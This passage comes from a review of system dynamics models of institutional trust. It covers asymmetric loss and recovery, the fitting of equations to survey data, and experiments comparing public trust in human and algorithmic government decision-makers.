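The equations also contain an asymmetry in the opposite direction. The fear that clients' records would leak falls as the bureau and the center reassure people, and nothing in the published structure can raise it. The model cannot represent an actual leak, which would probably be the most damaging event in a project like this.

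Some researchers treat trust and distrust as two separate quantities because they seem to form in different ways. Luna-Reyes and Andersen doubt that two are needed. Their partial experiments with the model suggest that a single scale, with distrust represented as a lack of trust, can produce the different patterns of formation. A modeler can therefore start with one scale and add a second only if the data require it, although the experiments don't prove that trust and distrust are one quantity.

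### Trust and confidence in government

Martinez-Moyano and Samsa's *A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government* considers government as a whole, linking trust to how a government behaves and confidence to the outcomes it achieves. For example, a government that honestly does its best in a flood may keep people's trust but lose their confidence if the outcome is poor. Earle and Siegrist draw a similar distinction but tie trust to shared values.

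One theory holds that people perceive an institution's performance through attention, memory and expectations, each of which could make trust easier to lose. In a model, greater attention to failures would increase the number that reduce trust, while longer memories of failures would make their effects fade more slowly.

People's expectations of a government change with experience. Suppose a government's performance rises from 50 to 70 for several years and then returns to 50. At first people expect 50 and are pleasantly surprised. After some years they expect 70, so the return to 50 disappoints them, even though that level once satisfied them. A reformer may therefore lose trust by failing to sustain an improvement, even if nothing is worse than before the reform. The same process would help a government after a long bad period, since people would by then expect very little.

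*An Action-Perception Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government*, which builds on that work, adds people's decisions to the loop. People act on their judgments of the state of things, and the results change what they and others perceive and expect. For example, if a rumor spreads that a city's water is unsafe and residents buy up all the bottled water, neighbors who see the empty shelves may believe the rumor and lose confidence in the water company, even though the water hasn't changed.

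### Failures of ability and failures of character

Eight business consultants suggested a different kind of asymmetry. For *The Dynamics of Public Trust in a Business Organisation*, Powell and Onggo (2014) brought them together for two hours in July 2012 to discuss what makes the public trust a company. Working in pairs, the consultants drew diagrams of causes and effects, which Powell and Onggo combined into a single causal loop diagram. It shows what affects what but has no numbers, so it cannot be simulated.

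The consultants thought that people judge a company's ability first. As long as the company does its job, people trust it without examining its character. A failure of ability doesn't automatically reduce trust, but it prompts people to look more closely at the company's character, including how it reacts to the problem. Trust falls if they then doubt the company's character. The group saw little use in separating benevolence from integrity, two of the three components that Mayer and colleagues proposed.

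In a simulation, a drop in perceived ability would first start a review, and trust would then flow out of the stock only if the review went badly. Two agencies with the same failure could end up with very different levels of trust, depending on whether they admitted it. White and Eiser's experiments on concealed and admitted misses at a nuclear plant fit this quite well, except that trust still fell somewhat after an admitted miss.

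The consultants also thought that people's own experience outweighs anything they hear. They expected a customer whose experience contradicted a newspaper to give up the newspaper. If they were right, news of a scandal should affect trust in the police least among people who often deal with officers, and trust in a distant regulator could depend almost entirely on the news.

Powell and Onggo recognize that they can generalize only so far from eight consultants. Consultants don't represent the public, and because they advise companies for a living, they may overestimate how much competence matters to everyone else. The diagram is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

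### When a reinforcing loop causes a collapse

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries and forests, saw a similar loop between reputation, trust and reciprocity. When fishers keep to an agreed limit, they gain a reputation for it, so others trust them and become more willing to keep to the limit themselves. The loop can also run in reverse once people see a few others cheat.

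A fishing game could provide better data than the shelter project. An experimenter can ask fishers to choose a catch in each round, then compare their choices with a model's output. However, the catch measures cooperation, which can recover without trust, as it did for some of Lount and colleagues' participants. A model could therefore match every catch and still be wrong about trust.

Supply chains show how such a loop can turn a temporary loss into a lasting one. Imagine a manufacturer that shares its sales forecasts with a supplier as long as its trust in the supplier is at least 50 out of 100. With the forecasts, the supplier performs at 90. Without them it has to guess what to produce, and performs at 30. Trust follows performance with an adjustment time of four months, both up and down. (All these numbers are invented.)

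The manufacturer's trust in the supplier starts at 90, and then a fire stops all deliveries. If the supplier reopens after two months, trust has fallen to 55, but the manufacturer keeps sharing its forecasts and trust is back to 85 eight months later. If it reopens after three months, trust has fallen to 42 and the manufacturer has stopped sharing forecasts. Without them the supplier performs badly, and eight months later trust is at 32 and still falling. The extra month of disruption makes the loss permanent, even though the equation treats gains and losses identically.

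The remedy would be to restore the forecasts, although the trust figures alone might suggest that the manufacturer was unforgiving. An apology or patient waiting would work only if it brought trust back above 50. A fitted equation with a slow recovery time would miss this, because it would predict that trust eventually returns by itself.

### How the models compare and how far anyone has tested them

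| Model | What trust consists of | What raises or lowers it | Asymmetry | Data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna-Reyes | Average of calculative trust and perceived trustworthiness | Good and bad experiences; changes in perceived risk and benefit | No separate loss rate, but loops can produce one | Observation, interviews and documents from one project | Qualitative match to that project |
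| Luna-Reyes and Andersen | The same two parts, as a probability of acting | The same, plus how well each side knows the other's needs | Arises from the loops on a single scale | The same project and a second one | Participants' views of its structure, behavior and assumptions |
| *A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government* | Trust and confidence as separate quantities | Behavior for trust, outcomes for confidence | None stated in the abstract | Findings from cognitive psychology | None stated in the abstract |
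| Powell and Onggo | Judgments of ability, then of character | Direct experience, other people's opinions, the media and the company's reaction to problems | A failure of ability lowers trust only if character also comes into doubt | One discussion among eight consultants | Comparison with earlier research |

In all of these models, trust depends on what people perceive, so it can differ from what an institution deserves. In most of them, trust also affects what people learn next. The models differ more on what trust is made of. Only the shelter model includes numbers, so a modeler can't combine numbers across the models.

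The tests of the shelter model are fairly weak. Luna-Reyes claims only that the model can reproduce the general pattern of the project under reasonable assumptions. Luna-Reyes and Andersen went further by comparing its structure and behavior with project participants' experiences, but some participants had helped build the model, so they were partly judging their own work. The comparison with a second project, a database of contacts for the state office that monitors 3,200 local governments, examined the model's assumptions but not whether it could predict how trust would change there.

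A rising curve is also easy to reproduce. The simple stock equation would produce one if the bureau performed better than the providers had expected, and so would many models with quite different loops. *Knowledge and the development of interpersonal trust* (2004), which introduced the trust part of the model, acknowledged that more data would make it more valuable for building theory.

A harder test would set all the constants using one project and then predict trust in another. Guo and Yang came closer to this when they predicted individuals' trust in drones, although they used some of each person's ratings to adjust the model. No comparable test is available for the shelter model.

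Suitable data on government agencies are starting to appear. Van Fossen, Bakare and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Trust and Trustworthiness Perceptions in a Government Agency*, surveyed 97 Florida residents weekly about their trust in an agency, and noted that researchers still know little about how this trust changes. Weekly answers from the same people could show whether their perceptions of an agency change before their trust does, as the shelter model implies, or whether people who already trust the agency rate everything about it more highly.

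Such a survey would also need to cover a failure and a recovery, because trust rose in the shelter project and Luna-Reyes never observed the conditions under which his simulations predict a decline.

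## Equations for asymmetric trust and how to fit them to data

Even with a survey that follows trust through a failure and a recovery, a modeler has to choose an equation before fitting anything. At least four equations could express the idea that trust is lost faster than it is gained, and they imply different remedies after a scandal: more good news, more time, a longer record, or more contact with the people who now avoid the institution. In the examples below, trust runs from 0 to 100, and numbers without a named source are invented.

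### Separate weights for good and bad events

The simplest equation gives every event a fixed effect:

change in trust per year = g × G − b × B

G and B are the numbers of good and bad events that people notice in a year, and g and b are the points of trust that each one adds or removes. Dividing White and Eiser's averages of Slovic's ratings (4.73 for bad news and 3.07 for good) gives an estimate of 1.54 for the ratio of b to g. At that ratio, trust holds steady when 1 / (1 + 1.54), or about 39 percent, of the noticed events are bad. Suppose people notice 100 events a year at an agency, 45 of them bad, and each good event adds 0.1 points while each bad one removes 0.154. The agency gains 5.5 points a year and loses 6.9, so trust falls by about 1.4 points a year even though most of the events are good.

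However, a ratio of survey ratings can't be used directly as a ratio of flow coefficients. The coefficient b is in points of trust per event, while the students used a rating scale whose steps need not represent equal amounts of trust. If each step stood for twice as large a change as the one below it, an item rated 4.73 would change trust 3.2 times as much as one rated 3.07. Martinez-Moyano (2018), in *A Primer for System Dynamics Modeling and Simulation*, calls consistent units the most basic test of a model. The ratio of 1.54 is therefore only a starting value to vary.

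He also recommends trying extreme inputs, and this equation fails that test. If only 20 percent of the noticed events are bad, trust rises past 100 and keeps going. A common repair makes gains shrink near the top of the scale and losses shrink near the bottom:

change in trust per year = g × G × (100 − trust)/100 − b × B × trust/100

With a ratio of 1.54, trust settles at 72 if 20 percent of events are bad, and at 50 if 39 percent are.

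Both versions predict that trust in an institution does not change when people hear nothing about it. If a statistics office stayed out of the news for two years after a scandal, people should distrust it as much at the end of that period as at the start. A recovery in trust during those two years would count against both versions.

### Separate adjustment times

Another approach keeps the simple stock equation but lets trust move at different speeds up and down:

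change in trust per year = (perceived performance − trust) / τ

where τ is the upward adjustment time when performance is above trust, and the downward adjustment time when it is below.

In the earlier example, two bad years lowered trust from 60 to 41, and performance then returned to 60. With an upward time of two years, trust comes within one point of 60 after about 6 years. With an upward time of eight years, it takes about 23.5 years. Trust still recovers if performance holds, but few officials would still be in office by then.

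Making trust adjust more slowly upward than downward also lowers trust in institutions whose performance fluctuates. Suppose performance alternates quickly between 40 and 60, spending equal time at each. If the two adjustment times were equal, trust would settle near the average of 50. If the downward time is two years and the upward time is eight, trust settles near 44, where the slow rises and fast falls cancel out: (60 − 44)/8 = (44 − 40)/2. A modeler who adds random variation to performance, perhaps only to make the output look realistic, will therefore lower average trust by accident. The effect mostly disappears if people average performance over a year or so before judging it.

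Epidemic models have used a similar pair of delays for people's sense of danger. In *Essays on Modeling Human Behavior During Epidemics*, Babaei Shalmani (2026) credits asymmetric delays to two 2022 papers by Hazhir Rahmandad, one with John Sterman. Babaei Shalmani fitted such a pair to weekly COVID-19 cases and how much people moved around in the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. In most states, people responded faster to rising case rates than to falling ones.

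This suggests that people register deterioration faster than improvement. But the evidence concerns fear of a disease rather than trust in institutions, and lockdown rules also affected how much people moved. The fit allowed delays of up to 200 weeks although the data covered only about 139, so any estimates of very long delays are uncertain.

The equation predicts that trust falls faster than it rises when the gap between trust and performance is the same size. With time constants of two years for losses and eight for gains, trust should initially fall by 10 points a year when performance is 20 points below it, and rise by only 2.5 points a year when performance is 20 points above it. The changes in Americans' trust after a new party took the presidency don't fit this well, since supporters of the winning party gained about as much trust within months as the other side lost. The equation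 could fit these changes only if the gaps were much wider for the winners than for the losers.

### Learning from a record without bias

As the example of the mostly reliable automated aid showed, trust can also react more to failures than to successes when people treat all evidence equally. Suppose that a person's trust is simply the success rate so far:

trust = 100 × successes / (successes + failures)

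This is Guo and Yang's model with equal weights and no prior evidence. It describes someone who started with almost no opinion about the institution and updates beliefs by the rules of probability (a Bayesian).

After 98 successes and 2 failures, trust is 98. One more failure lowers it to 97.03, and one more success raises it to 98.02. The failure changes trust 49 times as much as the success. After 2 successes and 98 failures, the ratio reverses, and one success changes trust 49 times as much as one failure. In general, the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success is trust / (100 − trust), so it is 1 when trust is 50. (The starting opinion matters. A person who began with the equivalent of one success and one failure in mind would have a ratio of 33 after the same 100 cases.)

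People who distrust an institution should then respond most to good news about it. The studies of confirmatory bias by Cvetkovich and colleagues and by Conchie and Burns found the opposite.

This may not refute the equation, because distrustful people may not believe good news. For example, a resident who reads that a plant has passed its inspection may think a safe plant would pass 95 percent of the time. If she trusts the inspector, she may think a dangerous plant would pass only 30 percent of the time, so the news multiplies the odds that the plant is safe by 95/30, or about 3.2. If she suspects that the plant pays the inspector, she may think a dangerous plant would pass 90 percent of the time, so the news multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

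News that the plant had failed would still halve the suspicious resident's odds that it is safe, because she thinks a dangerous plant has a 10 percent chance of failing and a safe one has a 5 percent chance. Like the distrustful people in the studies, she responds more to bad news than to good, and her response is consistent with the rules of probability.

A fair test therefore has to measure both whether people believe the news and how they respond to it. If distrustful people still responded more to bad news than to good news when they fully believed both, unbiased learning could not explain the difference.

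As in Guo and Yang's model, a failure lowers trust less when an institution has a long record. After 980 successes and 20 failures, another failure lowers trust by about 0.1 points instead of 1. One could test the equation by comparing how much trust an old and a new agency lose after the same mistake, if both had equal trust beforehand.

### Avoided contact and two stable levels of trust

The three equations so far give people the same information whatever they think of the institution. If distrustful people stay away, trust can get stuck, as in the example of the manufacturer and its supplier. Suppose that an agency performs at 80, but people who have no contact with it rely on hearsay that puts it at 20:

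change in trust per year = (80 × c + 20 × (1 − c) − trust) / τ

Here c is the share of people who deal with the agency. Nobody does when trust is 40 or lower, everybody does when it is 60 or higher, and the share rises linearly in between.

| Trust | Share in contact | Perceived performance | What happens to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 20 | Stays |
| 45 | 25% | 35 | Falls toward 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | Stays until something disturbs it |
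| 55 | 75% | 65 | Rises toward 80 |
| 80 | 100% | 80 | Stays |

Trust in the same agency can settle at 80 or 20, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold of 50. If a scandal lowers trust from 80 to 55 and the adjustment time is two years, trust returns to within a point of 80 in under seven years. If the scandal lowers trust to 45, trust keeps falling to 20, even though the agency still performs at 80. To regain trust, the agency would have to bring people back into contact with it or correct the hearsay.

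Avoidance creates a threshold only if the feedback loop is strong enough. Two stable levels of trust can exist only where the loop's gain, the number of points perceived performance rises for each extra point of trust, is above 1. In this example, the gain is 3 when trust is between 40 and 60. If contact instead rose evenly from nobody at a trust of 0 to everybody at 100, the gain would be 0.6 and trust would have a single stable level of 50. The loop would lengthen the effective adjustment time from two years to five, but it would slow falls as much as rises. A weak loop of this kind therefore makes trust slower to change without making it asymmetric.

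This equation predicts that contact speeds up recovery even when the agency doesn't improve. A fire service could test this prediction by offering free home safety visits to a random half of the residents who distrust the service. If the visits went well but trust recovered no faster among residents who were offered one than among the other half, avoided contact would be a poor explanation for their distrust.

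### Slow recovery and incomplete recovery

A threshold is only one reason trust might not return to its old level. In Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, deception seemed to lower the level toward which trust recovered. Polls taken soon after a scandal may not be enough to tell such a partial recovery from a slow but complete one.

In the next table, trust starts at 41. In the middle column, it returns toward 60 with an adjustment time of eight years. In the last column, it rises toward only 51, with an adjustment time of three years.

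| Years since the low point | Slow but complete recovery | Quick but incomplete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| 16 | 57.4 | 51.0 |

The two recoveries stay within a point of each other for four years, and even after eight years they differ by less than an ordinary poll's margin of error. By then another event has probably disturbed the series. A modeler with only a few years of data should run both versions, because one implies that the institution just has to keep performing well and the other implies that something else has to change.

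### What a survey measures

A poll gives a noisy reading of trust, since it asks a sample of people:

survey result = what the whole population would have answered + sampling error

With a random sample of 1,000 people and a true figure near 30 percent, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 95 percent margin on a year-to-year change is about 4 points. Smaller changes could easily be chance. Most of the yearly changes in Gallup's series on American institutions are about this size or smaller. Weighting the sample usually widens the margin.

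The share of people who say they trust an institution also differs from the average level of trust. Suppose individual trust follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and people say yes if their trust is above 50. When the average falls from 40 to 35, the share saying yes drops from 31 to 23 percent, but when the average falls from 20 to 15, the share drops only from 7 to 4 percent. A recovery from very low trust therefore looks slow at first in the poll, even if the average climbs steadily. If a model's stock is average trust, the modeler should use it to calculate the share that would say yes and compare that share with the poll.

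### From lag coefficients to adjustment times

Statisticians often predict this year's value from last year's:

trust this year = ρ × trust last year + other influences

The lag coefficient ρ is the share of any gap between trust and its target that remains after a year. In the stock equation that share is e^(−1/τ), so the adjustment time is τ = −1 / ln ρ. A coefficient of 0.8 gives about 4.5 years. If the data come every two years, the formula becomes τ = −2 / ln ρ.

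A model that updates only once a year needs an adjustment time of 5 years to carry over the same 80 percent, because it moves trust in one jump instead of continuously. Martinez-Moyano says results should never depend on the time step, and the remedy is to shorten the step until the results stop changing.

Many studies don't estimate ρ. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) points out that researchers often leave past outcomes out of models that compare places over time, even where theory implies that the past matters. Such a model of trust would treat a scandal's entire effect as if it happened in the year of the scandal.

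Other studies estimate a separate coefficient for each past week or month. Zhang, Osi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to turn these coefficients into an average delay that a simulation can use. They applied it to COVID-19 deaths and people's movements in American counties and found an average delay of about 3.2 weeks nationally, but between 2 and 18 weeks in individual states. The adjustment time for trust could vary as much, in which case a single national value would fit few places well.

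Sampling error makes trust look less persistent than it is, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. Suppose the true coefficient on the previous year's trust is 0.8 and true trust varies over time with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each survey samples 1,000 people and trust is near 30 percent, sampling error would reduce the estimated coefficient to about 0.71 and the estimated adjustment time from 4.5 years to 2.9. Fitting the trust stock and the sampling error together avoids this bias.

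### An estimate from 38 countries

A study of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, shows how much the result depends on the method. Hussain and Ritzen (2023), in *The virtuous loop of quality of government (QoG) and institutional trust*, used the yearly share of people in each country who said they had confidence in the national government, from 2006 to 2021. Their equation for trust was roughly:

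trust = ρ × trust last year + effect of government quality + effect of economic decline and other conditions + a fixed level for each country

The paper combines six World Bank indicators, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, into one index of quality. The two lag coefficients it reports imply quite short adjustment times, but the plain correlation between one year's trust and the next implies a much longer one.

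| Method | Value | Implied adjustment time |
|---|---|---|
| Equation with quality, economic decline, conflict and migration | 0.337 | 0.9 years |
| Equation with quality and economic decline only | 0.508 | 1.5 years |
| Plain correlation between consecutive years | 0.883 | 8 years |

(The t-value printed beside 0.508 is −0.41, which must be a misprint, since the paper marks the coefficient as highly significant.)

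Most of the difference probably comes from lasting differences between countries. If people in one country always trust their government more than people in another, trust in one year predicts trust in the next even if trust responds to events immediately. The correlations over longer periods support this. If trust were a single stock that decayed at a constant rate, the correlation would fall to 0.54 after five years (0.883^5), but Hussain and Ritzen found 0.67. Fast changes around a stable national level would produce this pattern, and so would a fast-changing stock combined with a very slow one.

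In short series, ordinary regression with a fixed level for each country underestimates persistence, by roughly 0.1 with 16 yearly readings and a true coefficient of 0.6. Hussain and Ritzen cite methods designed to handle this bias, but a modeler should still place 0.9 years at the low end of the plausible range.

Economic decline clearly lowered trust. In the fuller equation, a one-standard-deviation decline lowered trust by about 7 points in the same year, and the coefficients imply a loss of 10 to 11 points if the decline lasted. The smaller equation implies a loss of about 3 points at first and 6 to 7 eventually. The effect of government quality was much less certain. It was about 16 points per standard deviation in the fuller equation, but less than a third as large and not statistically reliable in the smaller one. Government quality barely changed within countries over the period,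 so there was little evidence of how trust responds when it does.

The study also estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in trust raised the quality of government by about 0.045 standard deviations, which Hussain and Ritzen call very small. The product of the two effects is the gain of the feedback loop, and it is far below 1. Trust and quality may well reinforce each other, as the paper's title suggests, but these estimates provide no evidence of two stable levels. They do not rule out a threshold caused by avoided contact, which the study did not measure.

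The study uses one lag coefficient, ρ, for both rises and falls in trust, so it does not test for asymmetry, though the same data could be used to do so. Replacing the single economic measure with separate measures of worsening and improvement would show whether worsening affects trust more than an equal improvement. Letting ρ differ depending on whether trust was above or below its expected level would show whether trust moves faster in one direction. This second test is harder because it requires a good estimate of the expected level.

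### When different numbers fit equally well

In the equation with separate weights, b appears only in the product b × B. Ten noticed failures that each lower trust by 1 point therefore have the same effect as five that each lower it by 2 points. A series on trust alone, however long, can't show whether people notice many bad events or give a few of them a lot of weight. Modelers call a parameter like b unidentifiable.

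Publishing a complete record of good and bad events should raise trust if people respond equally to both but miss most of the good ones. It could lower trust if people already notice both but weigh the bad ones more heavily. To find out which explanation applies, a modeler can ask people which events they remember, or take the weights from an experiment such as Liang's and fit only the number of events noticed. The second option assumes that a weight measured in one setting holds in another.

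Sometimes it is best to leave a parameter out. *Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* describes a free parameter that Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman tried in their model of 92 countries and then dropped. It linked testing for the virus in hospitals to testing after death. They had no clear data to estimate it and feared that it would improve the fit "potentially for the wrong reason".

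The wrong equation can also fit the data closely. Babaei Shalmani showed this in a dissertation by fitting four versions of the delay to artificial data. In those data, perceived risk rose with a delay of 10 periods, fell with a delay of 30, and had an effect of exactly 1 on behavior.

| Assumed delay | Estimated delay in periods | Estimated effect (true value 1) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
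| None | – | −0.11 to 0.27 | 1% |
| Fixed shift in time | 17 | 0.56 to 0.85 | 49% |
| Gradual, same in both directions | 49 | 2.94 to 3.74 | 73% |
| Gradual, separate for rises and falls | 10 and 31 | 0.90 to 1.03 | 89% |

The version with equal delays explained 73 percent of the variation, a fit many researchers would be pleased with, but it estimated the effect at about three times its true size. In 100 further tests with other values, its estimates of the effect were worse than those from ignoring the delay. Even the correct version's estimates of each delay were off by about five periods on average.

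A modeler of trust can run the same check before using real polls by simulating trust with known adjustment times, adding the sampling error of a real survey, and seeing whether fitting the model recovers those times. If it can't recover them from artificial data, where the equation is certainly right, a precise estimate from real data means very little.

### Data that would separate the equations

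The most useful study would question the same people every month or so, from before a failure until well after it. It would record their trust, which good and bad events they had noticed, whether they believed the reports, and whether they had dealt with the institution. It would also need a measure of performance that does not depend on public opinion, such as audits or error rates. Hussain and Ritzen describe their index as perceived quality, so it may partly reflect public opinion.

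Months without news would be particularly useful for telling the two models apart. Trust should not change in those months if the weights are fixed, but it should keep moving toward performance if the adjustment times are separate, provided that people can still see how the institution performs. If recovery is slow only among people who stay away, avoided contact is the better explanation. Offering contact at random would provide stronger evidence, since people who stay away probably differ in other ways too.

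Small failures are nearly useless for measuring how fast trust changes. Suppose performance has returned to 60 and trust is at 41. After two years, trust will be at 53 if the upward time is two years and at about 45 if it is eight, a difference that a poll of 1,000 people can detect. If trust had only fallen to 55, the two figures would be 58 and 56, a difference within the margin of error. Even after the large fall, it is hard to distinguish an upward time of two years from one of three, because the difference after two years is under 3 points. Researchers could detect a moderate asymmetry with data on several large failures or with much larger samples.

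It also helps to observe improvements that do not follow a failure. Slow recovery after a scandal could come from a long upward adjustment time, a lowered target or lost contact. If trust also rises slowly when a well-regarded institution improves, a long upward adjustment time is the more likely cause.

### Testing a conclusion over a range of ratios

Since the data rarely determine the ratio, a modeler should check whether the conclusion depends on it. Sensitivity analysis, which Martinez-Moyano lists among the standard tests, does this by changing the assumptions and rerunning the model. He calls reproducing past data a weak test, though many people treat it as powerful proof.

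The earlier example, in which performance alternates between 40 and 60, illustrates this. The ratio here is the upward adjustment time divided by the downward adjustment time.

| Ratio | Level at which trust settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 48 |
| 2 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 44 |

Suppose the model predicts that trust will stay above 45 for any ratio below 3, but not for higher ratios. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting one forecast, because readers can judge for themselves whether a ratio of 3 is believable.

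The modeler should refit the other values each time the ratio changes, because otherwise most of the new versions will no longer match the past. Suppose that polls have long shown trust at 47. A model with a ratio of 1 matches the polls exactly if the institution's performance alternates between 37 and 57, and a model with a ratio of 4 does so if performance alternates between 43 and 63. But the two models predict different effects from a reform that would hold performance steady at its average. With a ratio of 1, the average is 47 and trust stays the same, while with a ratio of 4, the average is 53 and trust eventually rises by 6 points.

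The modeler should also repeat the exercise with the other equations. A ratio of 1 in the contact equation can still leave trust stuck at 20, and varying the adjustment times would not reveal that risk. If a policy works with separate weights and separate times but fails when distrustful people stay away, the next step is to find out how many of them stay away.

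## Evidence on trust in human and AI decision-makers

The equations so far do not depend on who makes an institution's decisions. A modeler who replaces officials with AI systems needs to know whether people react to both the same way. Experiments suggest that average opinions of human and AI decision-makers are fairly similar, but that one AI system's failure damages the reputation of other AI systems more than one official's failure damages the reputation of other officials. There is very little evidence on how trust in an AI system recovers over months or years.

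### Reactions to errors

The best-known early experiments used simple forecasting programs. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whether their rewards would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

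Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. The two results are compatible, since people may welcome an algorithm's estimates until they see it make a mistake. Irlenbusch argues in *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of economic experiments, that neither preference is a general attitude and that people rely on algorithms selectively.

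High expectations may explain part of the faster loss. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often believed algorithms performed almost perfectly but lost trust in them quickly after an error, whether or not it was serious.

Expectations matter most when people have little experience to support them. Suppose someone judges by the success rate so far, as in the equation for unbiased learning. In this invented example, his opinion of officials is equivalent to 80 successes and 20 failures, so another failure lowers his trust from 80 to 79.2. His opinion of a new algorithm is equivalent to 9.5 successes and half a failure, so one failure lowers his trust from 95 to 86.4. His trust in the algorithm falls about 11 times as much, although he treats all evidence alike. A success after that failure also raises his trust in the algorithm more, by 1.1 points compared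 with 0.2 for officials. If this is the main explanation, the difference should shrink as people gain experience with AI, and a modeler should not hold it constant for decades.

People may also expect a person to learn from a mistake but a program to repeat it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research in which errors reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, except when the algorithm could learn.

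Trust in AI can rise too easily as well. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore inferred too much from an AI's failures at tasks easy for humans and from its successes at hard ones. An AI system that misreads a simple form might lose more trust than it should, while one that passes a law exam might gain more. The asymmetry between losing and gaining trust would then depend partly on whether the public hears more about such failures or such successes.

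*What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a more recent experiment, found that people often ignore AI advice even when it is right. It compared the general public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. In easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. Participants did this significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, a general preference for one's own judgment could produce the same result, and the experiment did not measure how trust changed.

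### Average preferences

Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find a modest preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people responded less favorably to AI by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d). If ratings follow bell curves, someone rating a human would give a higher score than someone rating an AI about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no preference. The paper also argues that the preference is changing rapidly and often depends on how researchers study it.

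According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found across 163 studies that people preferred AI if they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not require personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. People would therefore probably accept an AI system that calculates tax bills more readily than one that decides who gets custody of a child.

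The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The second group strongly preferred human advice. Someone waiting for a decision on a disability claim belongs to neither group, because the result affects them but they cannot choose who decides.

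These averages could help set the starting level of trust in a model. They do not show how much a failure would change it.

### How far one government failure spreads

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in total, to test whether people who learn that one government algorithm failed expect other algorithms to fail. In a typical study, half of the participants read that an algorithm had failed in one state and then rated how likely an algorithm in another state was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The other half read nearly the same text about a person and rated another person.

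Several of the texts came from real news articles. One described a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after an algorithm recalculated her hours. Participants then judged the risk of wrong calculations in Kentucky.

| Subject of the decision | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
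| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits | 300, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud in benefit claims | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Disability benefits | 299, nationally representative | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
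| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Prevention of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Longoni and colleagues call this difference algorithmic transference. Across the 12 studies whose averages appear in the article, the difference ranged from 0.46 to 1.00 points and averaged 0.7. The two nationally representative samples, both with a d of 0.35, probably give the best estimate of the effect's size among American adults.

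They propose that this is because people think algorithms are more alike than humans are. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same job were (4.46), and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failures. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference.

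A study with 403 participants tested the explanation more directly. Some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. Reading this lowered the expected failure of another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person.

The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure, which left no comparison group. Participants may have expected more errors from algorithms all along. In several studies, all participants were told that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations are wrong, but they may still have thought that algorithms do worse than average. The contractor study is better evidence of spillover, since learning that algorithms differ should not by itself make any of them seem more reliable. But its text strongly hinted that participants should not generalize, and some may have just followed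 the hint.

Generalizing from one agency's AI system to another's is sometimes justified. Longoni and colleagues note that agencies hire different contractors or build their own systems, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But if several agencies used the same company's AI model, a flaw found in one agency would be evidence about the others. Officials trained in the same way can also share faults, but they rarely make identical errors.

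The extra spillover may be concentrated among people who are uneasy about technology. In another study, with 400 participants, it was statistically reliable only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology, a threshold slightly below the average score. A model could treat these people as a separate group with a larger spillover.

The way a news report describes a failure may also matter. In a study of 299 people, participants read about a failure by an algorithm, a person, or an organization, and then rated how much they expected another of the same kind to fail. The report on the organization didn't mention an algorithm. Ratings were similar for organizations (4.21) and people (4.46), and higher for algorithms (5.14). Distrust might therefore spread less after a failure if the public blames the ministry rather than its software.

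An algorithm's failure also made people less willing to apply for services elsewhere. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), parents averaged 3.97 for family aid if their own state used an algorithm and 2.93 if it used a person. Spillover could therefore start the loop of avoided contact at an agency that has made no mistake. People who need the money may still apply, relying on the agency without trusting it.

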